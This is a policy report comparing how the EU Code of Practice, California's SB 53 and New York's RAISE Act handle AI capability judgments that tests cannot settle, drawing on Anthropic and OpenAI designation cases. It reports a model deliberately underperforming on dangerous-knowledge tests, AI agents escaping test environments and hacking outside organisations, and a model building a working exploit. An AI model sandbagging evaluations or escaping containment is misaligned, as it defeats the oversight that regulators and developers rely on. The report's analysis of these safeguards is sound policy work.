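# How the EU Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act treat uncertain AI capability judgments

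## What is a precautionary designation, and which rules apply to it?

A precautionary designation is an AI company's decision to treat a model as having a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, when the company's tests have neither shown nor ruled out that the model has it. The company then applies the safeguards it had reserved for models that do have the capability.

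Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a precautionary designation in May 2025, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, made one in July. No law required either company to do so. Three sets of rules now apply to the most capable models, or soon will: the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They could require this kind of caution, give companies an incentive to exercise it, or leave the decision to each company.

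### How a safety framework works

Companies make these decisions under a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities the company looks for, how it tests for them and what it does if it finds them. Anthropic (2026) gives the example of biological skills that could help someone make a weapon. If a model exceeded a certain level of skill, called the capability threshold, the company would bring in stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The company sets the threshold in advance, which makes it harder to change the threshold after seeing the results.

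Anthropic's framework paired its thresholds with AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the baseline. ASL-3 applied to models that could significantly help people with a basic science education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version of the policy, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and uses two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. Critical includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

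An if-then rule depends on whether a model has reached a capability threshold, and tests often don't settle that. Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* put the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe. The stronger safeguards applied to a model that had reached a threshold and also, as Anthropic explained when it activated them, to a model it had not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" one. The policy allowed deployment if the model was far enough below the threshold, or if it had passed the threshold and the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. Anthropic could deploy a model that fell in between only if it treated the model as having passed.

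### Why the tests leave the answer open

A test records what a model did under one set-up. Drawing out everything the model can do, which researchers call elicitation, takes good prompts, the right tools and many attempts. A test that falls short on these makes the model look weaker than it is. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the report on tests and safeguards released with the product, gives an example. While the biosecurity group SecureBio was running two of its tests, the agent stopped working through long chains of searches and code and began answering after a single reasoning step of about 15 seconds. Its scores fell below those of o3, an older OpenAI model. The testers noticed, but in a less closely watched test the same fault would have looked like a lack of ability. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on the model's abilities for this kind of reason.

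A model may also deliberately underperform on capability tests. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra, its model of September 2026, to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, accuracy dropped from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The result shows that the model can underperform when told to, but not whether it did so in its real capability tests. Still, a drop of about 16 points is large enough to move a score across a threshold.

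Tests also measure the danger only indirectly. Companies can't let a volunteer build a biological weapon to see whether a chatbot helps, so they use proxies such as questions about failed laboratory protocols, written plans and simulated purchases. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic called text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real scenarios, which also depend on hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. It was unsure how help measured in a trial translates into help in the world, and the experts it surveyed disagreed about how much of a barrier hands-on skill is. Proxies can also become less informative as models improve. The previous Claude model had already beaten the expert average of 22.1% on one virology test, so Anthropic could no longer learn much from a high score on it.

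Trials with human participants come closer to answering the real question, but they were rare when companies made the first designations. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one for Anthropic and none for the six other companies it reviewed. Such trials are also slow. Anthropic later supported an extensive one in a real laboratory and found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished. The company calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the passes don't prove that the risk is high.

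### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

In the main human trial behind the Claude Opus 4 decision, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only ordinary internet resources, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the internet-only group an average score of 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 an average of 63%, an increase by a factor of 2.53. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a factor of 2.8 or less kept risk acceptable and that 5 or more meant significant additional risk.

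Claude Opus 4 passed on that scale, but Anthropic judged the result "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. The arithmetic supports that judgment, because if the internet-only group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have given a factor of 2.86. The groups were so small that a difference of three points could easily be due to chance.

The other evidence pulled in both directions:

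- On two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treated scores under 50% as ruling the danger out and scores over 80% as ruling it in, the model scored 83% and 72%.
- On 33 questions about biological weapons it beat experts on 17, against a threshold of 27, and did slightly worse than its predecessor.
- Deloitte's specialists saw substantially increased risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, along with critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers.
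- Every participant in the human trial made at least one critical mistake.

Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, also scored between 50% and 80% on both virology tasks. Anthropic decided that it did not need ASL-3, citing its weaker results elsewhere, including a factor of 1.70 in the human trial. A score in the doubtful range therefore did not settle whether the model needed ASL-3, and Anthropic had to weigh all the evidence.

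Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company had "not determined whether the ASL-3 Standard is required" for Claude Opus 4, though it had determined that the model did not need the stricter ASL-4. Anthropic activated classifiers, separate models that read conversations and block help with biological weapons, and tightened security around the weights. It reserved the right to return to ASL-2 if further testing cleared the model. Its two explanations for the decision are not quite consistent. It wrote that its policy *required* the higher standard for any model not shown to be far enough below the threshold, which would have left it no choice, but also that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution". Whether the policy required or only allowed the higher standard would matter under any law that holds a company to its own framework.

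OpenAI based its decision two months later on a different argument. ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks, was only a little better at biology than earlier models. It scored below the median expert on a test of repairing faulty laboratory protocols. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that had its refusals removed. They saw substantial potential for it to help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, but thought beginners would still need practical skills. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

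OpenAI stated that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its definition of High, but it treated the model as High anyway. It reasoned that earlier models had already been "on the cusp" and that a series of seemingly minor improvements can take a model past the threshold without any one of them appearing decisive. This is a sound reason not to judge each release only against the last one. But it does little to establish where the threshold is, and a company that relied on it alone could not explain why it had designated this model and not the one before.

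### GPT-6 Astra

More than a year later, OpenAI was still making precautionary designations in biology. The GPT-6 Astra system card, published on 3 September 2026, reports four tests of laboratory know-how, the lack of which OpenAI believes holds novices back. Astra exceeded the indicative threshold on three of them, but two of those may have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI concluded that the model should be "precautionarily treated as High" and added that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

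One of the four results depends entirely on how refusals are counted. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical know-how, and the threshold is 80%. Astra, which was trained to decline some dangerous requests, refused to answer many of them. Its score is 63% if refusals count as wrong answers and 90% if they count as right, on the theory that the model may have known the answer and declined to give it. OpenAI uses 90% as a conservative upper bound. The true score is presumably somewhere between the two figures, so it could be above or below the threshold.

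The card is also inconsistent about what OpenAI found. The chapter summary says OpenAI "determined" that Astra reaches the High level in biology, while the detailed section describes the designation as a precaution.

In cybersecurity, doubt about the same model lasted less than a month. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability, roughly the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model met the threshold. In the meantime, Astra had found unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened browser and turned them into a working attack that took over the host computer. A company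 can safely test whether an exploit works on its own machines. Biology has no equivalent check, which is probably why doubt there lasts so much longer.

### An invented borderline model

Real cases involve a dozen tests and a good deal of judgement, so a simpler, invented case makes the rules easier to compare. In this case, a company's framework sets its threshold at 50% on a weapons-planning test. The company's model scores 42%, but the company's tests have understated ability by up to 10 points in the past, so the true figure may be as high as 52%.

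The model has crossed the threshold only if the test understated its capability by at least 8 points. The company knows the worst past error and little else, so it can confidently say that it "cannot rule out" a crossing, but it cannot reliably estimate the probability. The probability would be one in five if every error from 0 to 10 points were equally likely, but the company has no good reason to assume that. It could apply the stronger safeguards now, release the model with ordinary ones, or hold it back and keep testing.

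### The three instruments

Company frameworks came before all three sets of rules and, GovAI notes, served as a foundation for them. The EU code is voluntary. A company can sign it to show that it complies with the AI Act, which binds the company whether or not it signs. The two state laws bind developers directly. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places additional duties on "large" developers, those that also have annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The amendment of 27 March 2026 introduced the same compute and revenue thresholds, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

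| Instrument | Who is covered | Binding or voluntary | From what date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, Safety and Security chapter | Signatories with general-purpose models that pose systemic risk; the AI Act presumes such risk above 10^25 operations | Voluntary; the AI Act duties behind it are binding | AI Act duties since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; additional duties above $500 million in revenue | Binding | 1 January 2026 |
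| New York, RAISE Act | Same size thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Binding | 1 January 2027 |

Anthropic and OpenAI made their 2025 designations before any of these duties applied. Precaution therefore does not depend on law, but the actions of two companies following their own policies don't show what a less careful competitor would do. By the time OpenAI released Astra, the AI Act and the California law were in force, and companies had begun to write documents with such rules in mind. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to match the California law and the EU code. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework, which includes practices beyond what the law requires, as the foundation.

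The invented company is large enough for both state laws to apply, operates in both states and in the EU, and has signed the code. A rule *requires* precaution if the company would break it by releasing the 42% model with ordinary safeguards. A rule *rewards* precaution if the designation lowers the company's legal burden or exposure, for example by sparing it a report or giving it a better defence against a regulator. A rule that does neither is *neutral*. A neutral rule can still leave a cautious company worse off. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's precautionary designation of another model, GPT-5.3-Codex, led to an allegation that OpenAI had broken SB 53.

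## Does the EU code require safeguards when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out?

The EU code largely requires safeguards when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out. A company that has signed the code may release a model only after determining, with a margin for error, that the model's risks are acceptable. But the company chooses the size of the margin and does not have to declare that the model has crossed a capability threshold.

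The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out these duties in ten commitments, divided into more detailed "measures". Opening recitals explain the aims, and appendices cover matters such as testing.

### The recitals

Under recital (a), signatories recognise that they will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method is enough for systemic risk to be "conclusively ruled out". The glossary places the state of the art beyond accepted best practice. The exception lets a company with an obviously harmless model use simple tests, but a company that has made a "cannot rule out" determination can't use it.

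Recital (g) invokes the precautionary principle, which in EU law allows protective action against a possible danger before the science is complete. Signatories recognise its "important role" where data are too scarce or too poor for a full assessment, which fairly describes the data from tests for biological weapons skills. But the recital's only practical consequence is that companies should consider trends in research and adoption when they identify risks. Weapons risks don't need identifying, because they are already on a list that every signatory must assess.

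Recital (g) therefore doesn't oblige a company to add safeguards, but it has an indirect effect. Under recital (i), signatories accept that the chapter should be interpreted in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. If the AI Office and a company disagreed about whether a safeguard or a margin was "appropriate", the AI Office could cite both recitals in favour of the more cautious answer.

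### Tiers and the safety margin

The main rule is in Measure 4.1, which requires a signatory to explain in its safety framework how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For four risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation), it must define measurable systemic risk tiers based at least partly on what the model can do, including one that the model has not reached. The framework also describes in general terms which safeguards each tier would require. An ordinary capability threshold, such as the invented company's 50% line, can serve as a tier.

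The company then applies its criteria with a safety margin. Samwald and colleagues require the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and to take into account uncertainty about:

- the sources of the risk, for example because the model may become more capable after the assessment
- the assessment itself, for example because of under-elicitation or because similar assessments were inaccurate in the past
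- the safeguards, which attackers may get around or switch off

The second item could have been written for the invented model.

Signatories must test well even if they apply a wide margin. Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises both under-elicitation and deliberate underperformance by the model. Testers must draw out at least as much ability as the relevant attackers could. Under Appendix 3.4, they must also have enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. If refusals left a model's true score unclear, as with GPT-6 Astra, the signatory would have to try to narrow the range of possible scores before deciding what margin to apply.

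Appendix 3.5 also requires companies to use independent outside evaluators. A company is exempt if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone qualified. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The lack of an outside evaluation is therefore a reason for more caution, but the code does not specify how much more.

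### The decision to proceed

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If it can't reach that conclusion, including when the question remains unresolved, it must take appropriate measures before it proceeds: restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again. The same applies if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon stop being acceptable. For example, a signatory that plans to give a model new tools next month, and expects them to move the model into a higher risk tier, can't rely on this month's score.

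This puts the burden of proof on the company, as Anthropic's 2025 policy did. But that policy required a judgment about the model's capability, while the code requires a judgment about whether the risk is acceptable, taking safeguards into account. A company that doesn't know whether its model could help build a weapon can therefore decide that its safeguards make the risk acceptable either way. The code can require precaution without requiring a precautionary designation because the company never has to settle the question of capability, or announce that it is treating the question as settled.

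### The invented model under the code

The hypothetical company's model scored 42%, below the 50% tier, but the true figure may be as high as 52%. The company has three lawful options under the code.

A company that cannot rule out a dangerous capability can treat the corresponding tier as reached and apply the stronger safeguards. This amounts to a precautionary designation, even if the company doesn't call it that. The company must still test whether the safeguards work, including against people trying to defeat them.

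The company can instead argue that the risk is acceptable with ordinary safeguards, even with the margin included. Better elicitation might help by reducing the margin. If the company could show that its improved test understates ability by no more than 5 points, and the model still scored 42%, the upper figure would fall to 47%. Or the company might show that it deliberately set the tier well below the level where the danger begins, so that a model at 52% would still pose an acceptable risk.

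Finally, it can hold the model back and keep testing. It can't ignore the 10 points and release the model on the basis that 42 is below 50.

The result of the second course depends heavily on the size of the margin, and the code gives no number, formula or confidence level for it. A margin of 7 points leaves the model below the tier at 49%, while a margin of 9 points puts it above the tier at 51%. Two companies with identical evidence could therefore reach opposite conclusions and both claim to have followed Measure 4.1.

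A company that preferred a 7-point margin could argue that 10 points was its worst past error, not a typical one. That is reasonable for under-elicitation alone, but the margin must also cover other uncertainties. If the company allowed 5 points for under-elicitation and 4 for improvements after release, adding them would bring the margin back to 9. The code leaves open whether to add them, but a company that used its whole margin on past test errors would have trouble explaining what it had allowed for the other uncertainties.

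### What the company has to write down

The company must defend its choice in a Model Report to the AI Office. Measure 7.2 requires the report to give a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including details of the safety margin, and to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For the invented model, one such condition would be a new prompting technique that raised its score by 8 points.

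Measure 7.3 requires the company to report all test results relevant to understanding the risk, how it drew out the model's abilities, and, where that applies, how the scores compare with human ones. The company must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. It must also explain uncertainties, but only about how people will use the model and build it into other systems. Uncertainty about what the model can do enters the report mainly through the details of the margin, so a company that described its margin vaguely would leave out the information that matters most in a borderline case.

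The AI Office gets the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. Measure 7.7 lets the company send it up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. Even then, the company must send an interim version without delay, including the justification and the margin. But the code doesn't make the company wait for approval, and the AI Office may first learn of a thin margin on the day of release.

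Measure 7.6 also requires a signatory to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification, such as better testing methods or a change in the model's abilities. For its most capable models, it must send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions. A company that released the 42% model with ordinary safeguards would have to revisit that decision if researchers found a better way to elicit weapons-planning skills, even if the model had not changed.

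The public may see much less, because Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and lets them remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but it does not have to give the size of the margin. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether a company released a model because the evidence was reassuring or because it chose a small margin.

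### Proportionality and "similarly safe" models

Under recital (c), however, the degree of scrutiny, and especially the detail in the paperwork, should be proportionate to the level of risk. A company could cite this to justify a lighter assessment of a model that seems to be below the relevant tier. That argument is circular for a borderline model, because the company doesn't yet know the level of risk that should determine how much scrutiny is needed. The recital also doesn't remove the margin in Measure 4.1. It better supports writing a short report on a clearly weak model than using a narrow margin for a borderline one.

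Appendix 2 gives companies a more concrete incentive to find no added risk, because it reduces their duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 or have completed the full assessment, and there must be no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must not raise any materially different risk scenario, and its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must not be higher by more than a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard small gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk.

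If the model qualifies on a given risk, the company doesn't need outside evaluators before release and doesn't have to give them free access afterwards. If the model qualifies on every identified risk, the company also doesn't have to provide the six-monthly updates. It may not need to publish a summary either.

Suppose the invented company's previous model scored 40% and passed its full assessment. The company would be tempted to call the new model, which scored 42%, similarly safe and skip the outside evaluation, which is the step most likely to reveal that its tests understate ability. Samwald and colleagues anticipate part of this problem by requiring a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and missing information in this comparison too. The two-point difference may really be small if the test understates both models equally, but if it understates the new one by 10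 points and the old one by none, the true difference is 12 points. The company would need some reason to believe the errors were similar for both models.

It is harder to guard against a series of small capability gains, the concern behind OpenAI's designation of ChatGPT agent. Appendix 2 lets a company disregard minor improvements in each new model. It is unclear whether a model that received less than a full assessment on this basis can serve as the reference for the next. If it can, a company's models could gradually become much more capable than the last one it fully assessed.

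The appendix makes it somewhat harder for a company to drop precautions it has already taken, because the comparison covers safeguards as well as abilities. Claude Opus 4 was on the market before July 2025, so Anthropic could in principle use it as a reference. But it would be hard to call a new model with the same abilities similarly safe without the ASL-3 safeguards, since their absence could foreseeably increase the risk.

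### Is there too much discretion?

The company sets the tier, chooses the margin and then decides whether it has passed, so a company that wanted to release the 42% model could make that possible at any of these steps. The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating risk. A regulator could base an argument on that definition, but it doesn't include a figure to enforce.

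In recital (f), Samwald and colleagues explain this flexibility by saying that finding the most effective ways to make these models safe "remains an evolving challenge" and that they want companies to be able to develop better methods. A fixed margin would also work badly in practice. Ten points on a multiple-choice test aren't equivalent to ten points on a trial with human participants, and a company could get around the margin by switching to a test on which its model did worse.

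Commentators who welcomed the code focused more on its likely effects. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) calls it a "powerful incentive" towards measurably safer practices. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, and suggests it may influence expectations worldwide.

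The drafters have a good case against a universal number, but a weaker one for setting no minimum method at all. The code could, for example, have required a margin at least as large as the biggest error the company had found in similar tests, unless the company could show it had fixed the cause. That rule would work for any kind of test and would lead to the more cautious decision in the invented case. As the code stands, the check on a small margin is that the company must explain it to the AI Office, so much depends on how closely the AI Office reads the explanation and what it can do about a bad one.

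### The law behind the code

The chapter's chairs and vice-chairs, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, say the chapter specifies "a way of complying" with the AI Act's duties for the most advanced models. Article 55, which contains those duties, requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks but doesn't include the code's safety margin or tiers. A company that hasn't signed the code may therefore try to show by other means that it has dealt with the uncertainty.

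The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to prove compliance. But the code's objectives state that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the Commission could accept that a company had followed every step and still find that it had failed to mitigate a risk.

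The Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Most of the companies known for making precautionary designations have therefore accepted the margin. Meta, also a large developer, is not on the list and has not accepted it.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. Refusing a request for information can by itself lead to a fine, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market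 access*.

The power to evaluate a model matters most for borderline cases. The AI Office could run its own test on the 42% model and see whether the score rose. The European Commission has adopted detailed rules for such evaluations, including how it selects independent experts to help. It is less certain that the AI Office has enough staff. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The two figures may not cover the same jobs, but they suggest that the AI Office can't retest every doubtful model.

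The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it demanded information on security and copyright from leading developers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. By October it was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments over the summer and hacked outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a press report that both companies had volunteered documents, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and then sent formal requests.

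*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations of both companies could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing" the replies.

Those cases concern containment during testing, so they may not show how large a safety margin the Commission expects. They could still determine how early in a model's life the Commission can enforce precautions. The code covers development and internal use as well as release, but the AI Act exempts research activities, and lawyers doubt that the Act covers incidents during testing. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the escapes could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the lawyers are right,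 the Commission might be unable to act while a company was still testing a borderline model in-house. The exemption would give the invented company little protection once it put the 42% model on the market.

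## Do California and New York require precaution, or only that companies keep their own rules?

California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Neither state requires extra safeguards when a company can't rule out that a model has a dangerous capability, unless the company's own framework does. New York's legislature passed a stricter rule in June 2025 that would have let a court judge the release of such a model, but the state repealed it in March 2026.

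### What SB 53 requires

California's main duties are in section 22757.12 of its Business and Professions Code, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added. A large developer must write a frontier AI framework, post it prominently on its website and comply with it. The framework has to explain the company's approach to ten subjects. Three of them bear on doubtful test results:

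- defining and assessing thresholds to identify whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk"
- applying safeguards based on the results of those assessments
- reviewing the results and the safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company

The company must cover these subjects, but it decides what to write about them. It sets its own thresholds and need not include a margin for test error or a rule for borderline results. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for lawmakers, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), says that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Read literally, this would mean a company could comply by explaining that it does very little.

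The phrase "could pose a catastrophic risk" does not seem to cover models whose capabilities are in doubt. "Could" describes what a capability might lead to. The threshold is for deciding whether the model *has* the capability, which is the open question in a borderline case.

No section of SB 53 imposes a duty of precaution. The phrase "reasonable precaution" appears only in the findings, where the legislature explains why it acted. It found that AI systems developed without such precaution could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, and that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The Act tells courts to interpret it liberally in light of its purposes, so California's attorney general could cite the findings if one of the Act's existing duties were ambiguous.

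When a large developer deploys a new model, it must publish a transparency report summarising its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card can serve as the report. The developer must also review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

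### False statements and broken frameworks

SB 53 bars developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

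The invented company might believe that its model, which scored 42%, lacks the weapons-planning capability. But if it announced this, it would struggle to show that the claim was reasonable, because it knows that its tests have understated ability by up to 10 points. If it instead reported its uncertainty, and the model later scored 52% on a better test, the exception should protect the earlier statement.

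The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Violations include misleading statements, missing or inadequate documents, unreported safety incidents and failure to follow the company's own framework. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

The good-faith exception covers only statements. A company that honestly misread its framework and released a model without the safeguards the framework required could not use the exception to defend the release. A court might still consider the violation less severe because the mistake was honest.

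Lawmakers narrowed SB 53 to answer its opponents. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they added the good-faith exception, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030. An auditor could have checked how a company applied its framework to unclear results. Without audits, the state depends more on employees. The law protects those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law and report it to the attorney general. These employees are also the most likely to know about a 10-point testing error that a public summary left out.

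### One model, two frameworks

Suppose the invented company's framework calls for stronger safeguards whenever the company "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed the 50% threshold. The company can't rule that out for the 42% model, so if it released the model with ordinary safeguards, it would violate its framework and therefore SB 53.

Suppose the framework calls for stronger safeguards only when tests have "demonstrated" that the model has crossed a threshold. A score of 42% does not demonstrate that, so the company may release the model with ordinary safeguards. It must still summarise its tests without misleading anyone, but SB 53 does not forbid the "demonstrated" wording.

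The legal duty depends on whether the company wrote "cannot rule out" or "demonstrated" in its own rules, even when the evidence and the danger are the same. Writing "cannot rule out" also exposes the company to a penalty it would avoid by writing "demonstrated". The EU code, by contrast, requires a safety margin whichever phrase a signatory uses.

Real frameworks can be harder to classify. Anthropic's account of its Claude Opus 4 decision did not make clear whether its policy required the higher standard or only allowed it. Under SB 53, a company would have a legal duty to apply such a standard only if its policy required it.

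A company could change its cautious wording under SB 53. It would have to publish a justification, but the law sets no test for whether the justification is good enough. The company has 30 days after the change to publish, so it might try to switch its wording to "demonstrated", release the model the next day and publish the new framework weeks later. The attorney general could reply that a company must comply with the framework it has *published*, which until then would be the old one. The text doesn't settle the point, but the attorney general's reading makes more sense, because a duty to follow a public document would mean little if a company could replace it in private.

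### Does a precautionary designation admit a catastrophic risk?

Both state laws define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to mass casualties or very large losses. A company that treats its model as dangerous might worry that this admits such a risk exists. Neither law defines "foreseeable" or "material", so what follows is inference from the text.

A designation is good evidence that the company foresaw the danger, because the company wrote it down, but it is much weaker evidence that the risk was material. A "cannot rule out" determination describes the limits of the tests, and the invented company can't reliably estimate the probability that its model has crossed the threshold. Even if that probability were one in five, a catastrophe would still be far less likely, because someone would also have to misuse the model, get past the safeguards and succeed.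 The definition concerns the risk from developing, storing, using or deploying the model, and stronger safeguards reduce that risk.

A company's threshold may also differ from the legal one. The state definition of catastrophic risk covers "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, which Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, calls a relatively high standard. A company may set its own threshold lower so that safeguards are ready early. Its model could then cross that threshold without creating a catastrophic risk under the state definition.

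Even a clear admission of catastrophic risk would not violate SB 53, which doesn't prohibit it. But if the company also told the public that the model posed no such risk, the attorney general could use the designation to show that the statement was misleading. SB 53 also leaves other legal duties in place, so after an attack, a victim suing for negligence might cite the designation to show that the company foresaw the danger. The company could cite the same document to show that it took care. A company that had the same test results but made no designation would have only the first of these problems.

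### New York's first answer

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed by the legislature in June 2025, did more than require developers to follow their own frameworks. Before deploying a model, a large developer had to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it could not deploy the model if doing so would still create an unreasonable risk. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or certain crimes by an AI acting without meaningful human intervention.

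The bill left "unreasonable" undefined. A court would probably have weighed the likelihood and severity of the harm against the burden of preventing it, as courts do in negligence cases. That test leans towards precaution for the 42% model, because the possible harm is extreme, the chance that the model has crossed the company's threshold is more than trivial, and the company has already designed stronger safeguards for models above it. The company could answer that a novice would still lack laboratory skills, or that it had set the 50% line well below the level where danger begins.

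So the bill would not have required precaution in every doubtful case. The attorney general would also have had to show that the risk was unreasonable, whereas the EU code requires the company to determine that the risk is acceptable. But the choice between "cannot rule out" and "demonstrated" would not have decided the outcome, because a company could have followed its own protocol and still broken the law.

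The ban came with testing duties. The developer had to describe in detail how it would test whether someone could make the model more dangerous by modifying it, giving it more computing power or combining it with other software. Ordinary tests understate ability partly because they leave out these changes. The developer also had to record its tests and results in enough detail for a third party to repeat the tests, and keep those records until five years after the model's deployment ended. An expert who reran the weapons-planning test with better elicitation might have found the missing 10 points.

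The bill was weak in the cases that worry biosecurity experts. Harm inflicted by another person, such as a terrorist who used the model to build a weapon, counted only if, among other conditions, that person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The developer could have argued that an attack was possible but not probable, and doubt about the model's abilities would have strengthened the argument. The amended Act no longer contains this language, as Gluck points out.

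### Why New York changed it

Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

This objection is partly right. The company with the borderline model would have to decide before release whether a court would later find the risk unreasonable, with no number or official guidance to go on, and a wrong guess could cost up to $10 million the first time and $30 million after that. A cautious company might hold back a harmless model. But the vagueness also let the ban cover dangers and tests that nobody had thought of yet. New York removed the ban and created a regulator with power to make rules. It could instead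 have kept the ban and had a regulator explain how the ban applied to uncertain results.

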